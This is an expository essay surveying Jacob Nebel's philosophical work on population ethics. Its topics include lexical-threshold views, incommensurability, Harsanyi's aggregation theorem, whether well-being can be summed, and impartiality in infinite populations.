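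The mediocre lives are never better, because they never contain more of the important good. Without δ, a single excellent life would not be better than one short oyster-like life, since an advantage of 1 is less than Δ. Because the view uses only the differences between totals, adding the same people to both sides does not change the comparison, so separability holds.

Totalists who accept this view can reject the repugnant conclusion without claiming that one excellent life outweighs any amount of trivial good. They also avoid a problem for critical-band utilitarians, who had to accept that, for any number of excellent lives, enough mediocre lives would not be worse. On this view, any number of mediocre lives is worse than eleven excellent ones.

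### A sequence of slightly worse lives

Suppose we line up kinds of lives from excellent to mediocre, each only slightly worse than the one before. If some number of lives of the first kind is better than any number of the last, it seems that somewhere in the line, some number of lives of one kind must be better than any number of the very similar next kind. Critics of weak superiority find this absurd.

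Nebel replies that the argument assumes completeness. Even if no number of lives at one point in the sequence is better than *every* number of lives at the next, it does not follow that some number of the slightly worse lives is better, because the two populations may be incommensurable. This answer is only partial, since his view still implies that the sequence contains some life such that no number of the slightly worse lives that come next would be better than even one life of that kind.

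Nebel answers that this residual problem is an instance of the sorites paradox, which arises for nearly every vague word. Removing one grain from a heap never seems to leave something that isn't a heap, yet removing them all does. Likewise, a life that differs minutely from an excellent life seems to be excellent too, yet the last life in the line is not. On most theories that keep classical logic, there is a last excellent life, although it is vague which one. Nebel thinks that a sudden drop in value at that point is not much harder to believe than the sudden end of excellence. Philosophers who prefer to change the logic can apply the same change to the argument about lives.

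Nebel responds to the possible objection that a vague boundary should not carry so much moral weight by pointing out that we already let such boundaries do so. For example, it can be vague whether someone gave informed consent, and whether they did can determine whether an act was permissible.

In "A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology" (2022), Elliott Thornley argues that lexical views imply either that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse lives or that the ranking of populations is radically incomplete. Nebel's view has the second consequence. At the critical point in the line, one life is incommensurable with a trillion of its successors, or any larger number. Thornley also argues that Archimedean views, on which enough mediocre lives can outweigh any number of excellent ones, face an analogous dilemma, so the problem gives us little reason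 to prefer them.

Nebel gives an example that supports the same point. A sequence of lives runs from excellent to horrible, with each life containing one nanosecond less of mild pleasure than the one before. An ordinary totalist must say that, at some point in the sequence, any number of lives that are just worth living is better than any number of the next lives, which are not worth living. Ordinary totalism therefore also has an abrupt drop, though it comes at the boundary between good and bad lives, where we might expect a change in kind.

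### Lexical views and risk

Nebel considers risk the most serious problem for lexical views. He adapts an objection that Michael Huemer raised against Parfit's perfectionism. Suppose we can give money to one of two charities. The first will certainly provide trivial benefits, such as lollipops, to a great many people, while the second might free some enslaved children. If the second were certain to succeed, and the gain were large enough, a lexical view would require us to help the children however many lollipops the first could provide. The difficulty is deciding how likely success must be for this requirement to hold.

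If any chance of the important good is enough, we should give everything to schemes that will almost certainly fail. If nothing less than certainty is enough, the lexical view never applies in practice. A cut-off in between, such as one half, leads to a paradox. Suppose charities A and B each have an independent 0.4 chance of bringing about the important good. Neither chance reaches the cut-off, so we should not give to A and should not give to B. But there is a 0.64 chance that at least one succeeds, so we should give to both.

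Nebel instead calculates the expected amount of each kind of good and applies the lexical-threshold view to the results. Suppose Δ is still 10 and δ is still 1,000, the important good is worth 20, and the trivial charity provides 5,000 units of trivial good. A gift to A has an expected value of (8, 0). Since 8 is less than Δ and 8/5,000 is less than 0.01, the gift is incommensurable with helping the trivial charity, and we may do either. The same holds for B. Giving to both has an expected value of (16, 0), which is better than any amount of trivial good, so if the choice is between funding both and funding the trivial charity, we must fund both.

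So we are never required to give to both A and B while being forbidden to give to either. It may still seem odd that we can turn down each charity on its own but not the pair. Nebel compares this to a promise to give two cookies to a friend's two children. If you eat one, you have broken the promise, and you may do no additional wrong by eating the other.

The view also permits giving to the important charity however small its chance of success and however many people the trivial charity would help. Nebel grants that this seems too permissive when the chance is minuscule, but he replies that minuscule chances also cause problems for standard decision theory. Suppose we must choose whether a demon tortures 10<sup>301</sup> people for certain or tosses a coin until it lands heads, up to some maximum number of tosses. If he tosses the coin, he tortures 2 people if heads comes on the first toss,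 4 if it comes on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The coin looks like the better choice, since it leads to fewer victims unless it lands tails about a thousand times in a row. Yet each extra toss allowed raises the expected number of victims by one, so if the maximum is high enough, expected utility theory requires us to choose the certain torture of 10<sup>301</sup> people.

The comparison shows that ordinary totalists who maximise expected value cannot reasonably object to the permissive result, but it does not make that result any more plausible. Treating tiny probabilities as zero, as Kosonen proposes, would remove both problems but would violate Independence.

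### Nebel's doubts

Because the view gives unlimited weight to small chances, it also conflicts with minimal prudence, the premise that a slightly better mediocre life for certain can be better for Sally than a tiny chance of a wonderful one. On the same scale as before, suppose Sally can have either (0, 2) for certain or a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of (1, 0) and otherwise (0, 1). The gamble contains slightly more of the important good in expectation, so the certain option cannot be better for her, however small the chance. A supporter of the lexical-threshold view can therefore block Nebel's earlier argument for the repugnant conclusion, but only by rejecting minimal prudence, which Nebel still finds very hard to reject, according to a footnote in the 2022 paper.

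In another footnote, Nebel says that since writing the paper he has come to have "serious doubts about the possibility of incommensurability". He gives his reasons in *The case for comparability* (2022), written with Cian Dorr and Jake Zuehl, which defends completeness on the basis of ordinary language.

Dorr and colleagues' main evidence is how we reason when we compare things. If Ann's essay isn't as good as Bob's, it seems to follow that Bob's is better. This would not follow if the two essays could be incommensurable, because Ann's could then fail to be as good as Bob's without Bob's being better. The inference seems just as compelling with "beautiful", "interesting" or an invented adjective, and they think the best explanation is that it is valid.

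An opponent could answer that when we compare two things, we take for granted that they are comparable. But it doesn't sound presumptuous to say "Even if Ann's essay is as good as Bob's, she will only get a B" without knowing whether the essays are comparable. If the opponent were right, it should, just as it is presumptuous to talk about Ann's Ferrari without knowing whether she has one.

A further argument uses Strong Monotonicity, their name for the inference from "Ann is tall and Bob is not" to "Ann is taller than Bob". Imagine a series of careers as a clarinettist, each paying ten dollars a year more than the one before. If a small rise in salary would not settle the choice between music and law, then for any two neighbouring careers in the series, some career in law should be incommensurable with both. Suppose that one neighbour is good and the other is not. By Strong Monotonicity,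 if the legal career is good, it is better than the neighbour that isn't, and if it is not good, the good neighbour is better than it. Either way, it is not incommensurable with both. So any two neighbours must be both good or both not good, which means that either every career in the series is good or none is.

If incommensurability disappears exactly where careers start to be good, it must also disappear at many other places, because parallel arguments apply to "very good" and "extremely good". Nothing about music and law explains why it would disappear at these places.

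Erik Carlson and Olle Risberg claim in *In defense of value incomparability* (2024) that this argument is invalid and begs the question. They also challenge the apparent support for Strong Monotonicity, according to PhilPeople's summary of the response by Nebel and his co-authors. The original paper contains answers to the first two charges. It concedes that Strong Monotonicity does not entail comparability by itself, and adds the premise that chains of incommensurable careers cross the boundary between good and not good. It also maintains that a good career is obviously better than one that isn't good, and seems so whatever we think about comparability. The inference about the two essays does not depend on Strong Monotonicity, so Carlson and Risberg's challenge to that principle does not affect it.

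Dorr and colleagues use vagueness to explain why so many pairs seem incommensurable. When people say that a man with thinning hair is neither bald nor not bald, they mean that he is not definitely either. Similarly, when people say that neither of two careers is better and that they are not equally good, they may mean only that neither is definitely better and that they are not definitely equally good.

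In "Consequences of Comparability" (2021), Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl assume this form of completeness and conclude from it, among other things, that there is almost always a unique thing we ought to do. They acknowledge that opponents may treat these conclusions as reasons to reject comparability. If comparability holds, it undermines much of what made the lexical-threshold view attractive. Nebel had preferred that view to strong superiority because it leaves us free to choose between the prisoner's hours of torture and the headaches.

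With completeness restored, the collapse proof applies again. A totalist who keeps separability and transitivity has to accept either the repugnant conclusion or the claim that a single excellent life is better than any number of mediocre ones. Someone could keep the lexical-threshold ranking to describe a technical relation that resembles "better" but is incomplete. Dorr and colleagues consider a similar suggestion by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, and object that it would at best avoid a conclusion about the technical relation and would not solve the original puzzle about which population is better in the ordinary sense.

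## Whether well-being can be added up, and the problem of infinite populations

Totalists add one person's well-being to another's, whether they represent each life by a single number or, as in Nebel's lexical-threshold view, by a pair of quantities. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published one of the best-known arguments for ranking outcomes by a sum, without mentioning addition in any of his premises.

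### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi assumes that each person's preferences satisfy expected utility theory. If they do, we can assign numbers called utilities to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. He assumes that society's preferences satisfy the theory too. His last premise is a version of *ex ante* Pareto, on which society is indifferent between two prospects if everyone in it is. It follows, as Mongin (1994) states the result, that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

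*u* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *a*<sub>n</sub>*u*<sub>n</sub> + *b*.

Each *a* is a fixed weight for one person, and *b* is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The weights are positive if society also prefers whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody.

An example in Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) shows how the premises rule out a concern for equality. Suppose we think it better for Ann and Bob both to be at level 3 than for one to be at 8 and the other at 0. A coin toss that puts the winner at 8 and the loser at 0 is then certain to turn out worse than 3 each. But each of them has an expected level of 4 from the toss, so both prefer it if they maximise expected utility. Ranking outcomes by total well-being avoids this conflict, because the toss always gives a total of 8, compared with 6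 when both are at level 3.

Lara Buchak's rank-weighted utilitarianism gives a person's well-being more weight the lower she ranks in a distribution. It avoids the problem in this case by also letting people give extra weight to the worse results of a gamble. Nebel shows that this solution fails in other cases. Depending on how we extend the theory to uncertain prospects, it recommends some prospects that are worse for everyone, which violates *ex ante* Pareto, or some that are certain to turn out worse. Buchak's own veil of ignorance leads to a version that does both. Nebel and Stefánsson also describe calibration dilemmas for opponents of simple addition, which arise even without risk.

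Commenting on an overview of Harsanyi's theorem on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nebel pointed out that the theorem does not by itself guarantee one strange consequence that people find in utilitarianism, the possibility of a "utility monster" whose gains could outweigh everyone else's losses. Such a guarantee also requires utilities to have no upper limit.

### What the weights mean

A person's preferences fix her utilities only up to a choice of unit and zero, much as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. This makes it hard to see what a sum of different people's utilities could mean.

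| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Sum | Sum with Bob's scale multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 21 |

A has the larger sum on the original scales, but B does if we multiply Bob's numbers by ten. Both scales describe his preferences equally well. Dividing Bob's weight in Harsanyi's formula by ten restores the original order, but then we need to know what the weights should be. Giving Ann and Bob a weight of 1 each treats them equally only if one of her units is as large a benefit as one of his, which is an interpersonal comparison.

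Harsanyi thought that a broadly utilitarian theory followed from his premises even if we could not compare different people's benefits. Most of his readers disagree. John Broome holds in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that the theorem presupposes that we can make such comparisons and then gives us a way to make them. Suppose we judge that A is better than B, and that in moving from A to B, Ann loses 2 of her units and Bob gains 1 of his. We have then judged that her loss counts for more than his gain. On Broome's view, that judgement helps to make it true that her loss is larger. As Broome writes in a passage that Nebel quotes, "Ethical judgements help to determine our metric of good". This leaves little room for prioritarianism, since a benefit that counts for more would be a larger benefit.

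Nebel thinks Broome is wrong and Harsanyi was right. *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022) argues that neither the theorem nor its conclusion requires comparisons between people, provided we treat the weights as dimensional constants, which have units, rather than as bare numbers. A taxi meter, for example, charges so many dollars per kilometre and so many per minute and adds the results, although a kilometre is neither more nor less than a minute. If we measure the journey in metres instead, the number for the distance is multiplied by a thousand, the rate is divided by a thousand, and the fare stays the same.

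Likewise, Bob's weight could be one unit of overall goodness per unit of Bob's well-being. If we multiply his scale by ten, the weight becomes a tenth of a unit of goodness per new unit, and A still beats B by 4 to 3. If weights have units like these, the formula can rank A above B without implying that Ann's loss is larger than Bob's gain, just as we can't infer from the fare whether kilometres are larger than minutes. So the formula gives us no reason to accept Broome's further claim about the sizes of benefits.

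In *Utils and Shmutils*, Nebel (2021) argues for applying rules for ranking distributions to quantities of well-being, such as 1 util and 2 utils, rather than to bare numbers. A rise from 1 unit of well-being to 10 is a real improvement, whereas redescribing 1 unit as 10 smaller ones changes nothing. In bare numbers, the two look the same. Economists and philosophers have therefore supposed, mistakenly in Nebel's view, that neither should affect the ranking, which rules out many plausible views about distribution and population.

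None of this settles which weights are correct. Without interpersonal comparisons, it is hard to say what it would mean for the weights to favour Ann over Bob, or to favour neither. Nebel tends to think that we have some independent way of comparing people, so in defending Harsanyi he is addressing what the theorem needs, not arguing that comparisons are impossible.

The utilities also may not measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe in *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that if they don't, we might wonder whether the theorem supports utilitarianism.

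### Why comparing people is not enough

Even if we can compare how well off people are and how much they gain or lose, it does not follow that their well-being has a sum. We can add differences in temperature, but two rooms at 2°C do not have a combined temperature of 4°C, because 0°C is the point at which water freezes, not the absence of temperature. Masses and lengths can be added because zero mass is the absence of mass and zero length is the absence of length.

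In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel (2023) asks whether well-being can be added up, like mass, or cannot, like temperature. Broome argued that when the population is fixed, the total of people's utilities measures the total of their good, because the ranking by totals stays the same wherever we put the zero. Nebel answers that a stable ranking doesn't show that such a total exists. Ranking people by the logarithms of their heights gives the same order in inches or metres, but there is no such thing as the logarithm of a person's height. In Broome's case, the totals represent the sum of people's gains and losses between outcomes.

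When the number of people can vary, we need to know where zero is, because that determines whether an extra person adds to the total or subtracts from it. Setting zero arbitrarily can have absurd effects. In *Utils and Shmutils*, Nebel considers a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of people's well-being and sets zero at the worst level anyone would have under any available option. Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can give 1 unit to each or 3 units to Bob alone. Helping both scores 2 and helping only Bob scores about 1.73, so the prioritarian should help both. If we add a third option that would make both of them 100 units worse off, zero moves down by 100, and the scores become about 20.10 for helping both and 20.15 for helping only Bob. The prioritarian should now help only Bob, even though the only change is the addition of an option that is much worse for both.

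### Rods and lives

Adding lengths makes sense because we can lay rods end to end. Measurement theorists call this kind of operation **concatenation**. They call a property extensive if comparisons of it are transitive and complete and the operation meets three further conditions:

- It makes no difference how we group the rods when we join several together.
- Independence: joining the same rod to two others, at either end, does not change which is longer.
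- The Archimedean condition: no rod is infinitely longer than another. More exactly, if one rod is longer than a second, then enough copies of the first will make up for any head start we give to the second.

If all these conditions hold, we can assign numbers so that the length of two joined rods is the sum of their lengths. The only arbitrary choice is the unit. We don't have to stipulate a zero, because anything that makes no difference when added has a value of zero. Nebel looks for an operation that could do for well-being what joining rods does for length.

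Nebel first considers adding well-being by joining stretches of a life. Your well-being plus mine could be the value of a single life in which a stretch as good as your whole life comes before a stretch as good as mine. But Independence implies that the order of the stretches doesn't matter, and many people think it is better for a life to improve than to decline. It also matters how the stretches are related. Years of training to be an astronaut may be worth more if the person later goes into space. The Archimedean condition also implies that the life of McTaggart's oyster would be better than any human life if it lasted long enough. These problems bother Nebel enough that he looks for another approach. He also finds it unclear why adding across people should depend on adding across time within one person's life.

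Instead of dividing lives into parts, we could combine whole lives into a population. We then have to say what increases as the population grows. If it is the population's goodness, the conditions hold only if totalism is true. Egalitarians reject Independence, because adding the same people to two populations can introduce inequality into one of them and reverse the ranking. Yet many egalitarians want to say that total well-being is one of the things that matter.

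If the amount of well-being in a population is what increases, we have more or less assumed that well-being can be summed. Density can't be summed in this way. A heap of feathers doesn't contain more density than an anvil, however large the heap, and we would need a reason to think that well-being is different. A third possibility is that what increases is how good the lives are for the people who live them. But if everyone in one population is better off than everyone in another, it is natural to say that the first is better for its people, whatever the size of the second. A sum would favour the second if it were large enough and its people had good lives.

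Another proposal, from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, is to compare populations by asking which set of lives you would prefer to live in turn, without remembering any of them. This is impossible on some theories of personal identity, which hold that a person cannot survive without psychological connections to her past. The proposal also implies that if your life is good, it would be better for you to live it again and again, and that this would be just as good as living a series of different lives of the same quality. Nebel adds that it would be especially sad to spend a life working for justice and then come back as someone who wrecked everything you had achieved. All the proposals so far assume that a life's value doesn't depend on other lives, but it might, for example if your descendants slander you.

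The last proposal starts from facts that are good or bad for a person in the most basic way. That you are happy now may be one of them. It is also good for you that you are happy now and there are at least seven giraffes, but only because of the first part, so that fact isn't basic. The proposal combines basic facts with "and". A happy childhood followed by a sad adulthood may be worse than the two parts would suggest, and the proposal treats the decline as a further basic fact that is bad in itself. To add your well-being to mine, we replace the basic facts about each of us with equally good or bad facts about a single person, chosen so that they don't combine to produce any new basic facts. Our total is the value of all these facts together for that person.

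This proposal avoids the problems with the others, but it requires that any collection of facts about any number of people have suitable replacements that could all be true of one person. Such replacements may not exist if the most important things in life are patterns, such as the way a life's parts fit together. Nebel concludes that if this is what a sum of well-being requires, we should be quite unsure whether such a sum exists.

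### Whether ethics needs the sum

Whether well-being can be added up might not matter, because Harsanyi's theorem ranks outcomes by a sum of utilities and doesn't require that sum to represent a sum of well-being. But Nebel finds a problem with doing without a sum of well-being. Matthew Adler defends the principle that the ranking of outcomes should not depend on arbitrary features of the scale we use for well-being. If the scale's zero is arbitrary, this principle implies, given modest further assumptions, that adding a person makes things better when she is above the average level and worse when she is below it. So if everyone were at −100, a horrible level, it would be good to add people at −99. Nebel finds this unacceptable, and thinks we must either find a scale with a non-arbitrary zero or reject the principle.

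Nebel approached this problem in two ways in 2024. "Ethics without numbers" reworks the economist Amartya Sen's framework for ranking outcomes, replacing numerical utilities with the properties the numbers stand for, so that we can discuss what is measurable without first choosing a scale. "Extensive Measurement in Social Choice" assumes that each person's welfare is extensive. According to PhilPeople, it works out the consequences in two settings: a fixed population with no interpersonal comparisons, and variable populations with full comparisons.

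### Infinitely many people

Even if well-being can be added, totals are not much use when the population is infinite. An outcome with infinitely many people at level 2 is plainly better than one with the same people at level 1, but the total is infinite in both.

Impartiality is also harder to define. In finite cases we can use Anonymity, the principle that two outcomes are equally good if we can turn one into the other by rearranging levels of well-being among the same people. If infinitely many people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, every fourth person might have a good life in one outcome and every second person in another, with everyone else having a poor life. The second outcome is better for infinitely many people and worse for nobody. But both outcomes have infinitely many good lives and infinitely many poor ones, so we can turn one into the other by rearrangement, and Anonymity implies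 that they are equally good.

**Permutation Invariance** is a weaker principle, which requires only that rearranging the people in two outcomes in the same way doesn't change how the outcomes compare. Goodman and Lederman, in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024), support it by considering someone who ranks one outcome above another only when it is better for some people and worse for none. This seems perfectly impartial, and it satisfies Permutation Invariance, but it violates Anonymity in the example above.

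The weaker principle faces a problem when there is risk. We can divide the people into four infinite groups, so that group 1 contains persons 1, 5, 9 and so on, group 2 contains persons 2, 6, 10 and so on, and groups 3 and 4 follow the same pattern. We roll a fair four-sided die and follow one of two plans.

| Roll | Good lives under Few | Good lives under Many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | group 1 | groups 2, 3 and 4 |
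| 2 | group 2 | groups 1, 3 and 4 |
| 3 | group 3 | groups 1, 2 and 4 |
| 4 | group 4 | groups 1, 2 and 3 |

Anyone who does not have a good life has a poor one. Many gives each person a three-quarters chance of a good life, while Few gives each only a one-quarter chance. Many is therefore better for everyone, so by *ex ante* Pareto it is better overall.

Suppose the die lands on 1. We can pair each member of group 1 with one person from the other three groups, since both collections are infinite lists: 1 with 2, 5 with 3, 9 with 4, 13 with 6, and so on. If the two people in every pair swap places, Few's outcome becomes Many's, and Many's becomes Few's. By Permutation Invariance, if Many's outcome were better than Few's before the swap, Few's would also have to be better than Many's. They can't each be better than the other, so neither is better. The same reasoning applies to every roll.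 Many is therefore the better prospect even though it has no chance of producing a better outcome.

In a paper listed on PhilPeople, Nebel shows that, given plausible further assumptions, anyone who accepts Permutation Invariance has to reject at least one other attractive principle. This improves on a related 2020 result by Jonsson and Peterson. We can avoid this kind of conflict by giving up Permutation Invariance, *ex ante* Pareto, or the principle that a prospect is better only if there is some chance that it will turn out better.

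*Infinite Ethics and the Limits of Impartiality*, which appeared in *Noûs* in June 2026, is about what this kind of problem means for beneficence, the part of morality concerned with promoting people's well-being. Someone who wants only what is best for each person prefers Many to Few. If she is rational, she must prefer Many's outcome for at least one roll, since otherwise she would have no basis for preferring Many. If that roll is 1, she would choose good lives for groups 2, 3 and 4 over good lives for group 1.

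Her preference can't be explained by three groups outnumbering one, because each person in group 1 can be paired with one person in the other three groups, with nobody left over and the same amount at stake for both people in each pair. The three-to-one ratio also depends on the seating, since in a different order group 1 could fill three of every four seats. Someone who wants only what is best for each person doesn't care how they are seated, so her preference must come from caring about some people more than others.

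The weights in Harsanyi's formula support the same conclusion. If we give infinitely many people the same positive weight, the sum is infinite whenever everyone is at level 1 or above. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on keep the sum finite if well-being has an upper limit, but then the first person counts for twice as much as the second.

Beneficence is usually thought to be agent-neutral, meaning it gives everyone the same aims. If it also requires favouritism, the same people would have to matter more from everyone's point of view, and it is hard to see what could single them out. Nebel concludes that, on Harsanyi's individualistic approach, value must be fundamentally agent-relative, so what is best can depend on whose aims we are considering. Different people could then have different favourites, as parents do when they favour their own children.

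The conclusion depends on judging prospects by what they offer each person, and there are other reasons to doubt that we should. In the St Petersburg gamble, the prize doubles each time a coin lands tails, and the expected winnings are infinite. In *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, Goodsell (2020) uses a related gamble to show that central principles about the value of outcomes are inconsistent with Anteriority, the principle that two prospects are equally good overall if they are identical from the point of view of every possible person's welfare. Someone who responds by judging prospects by their outcomes can say that Many is no better than Few, although every one of the infinitely many people would choose Many.
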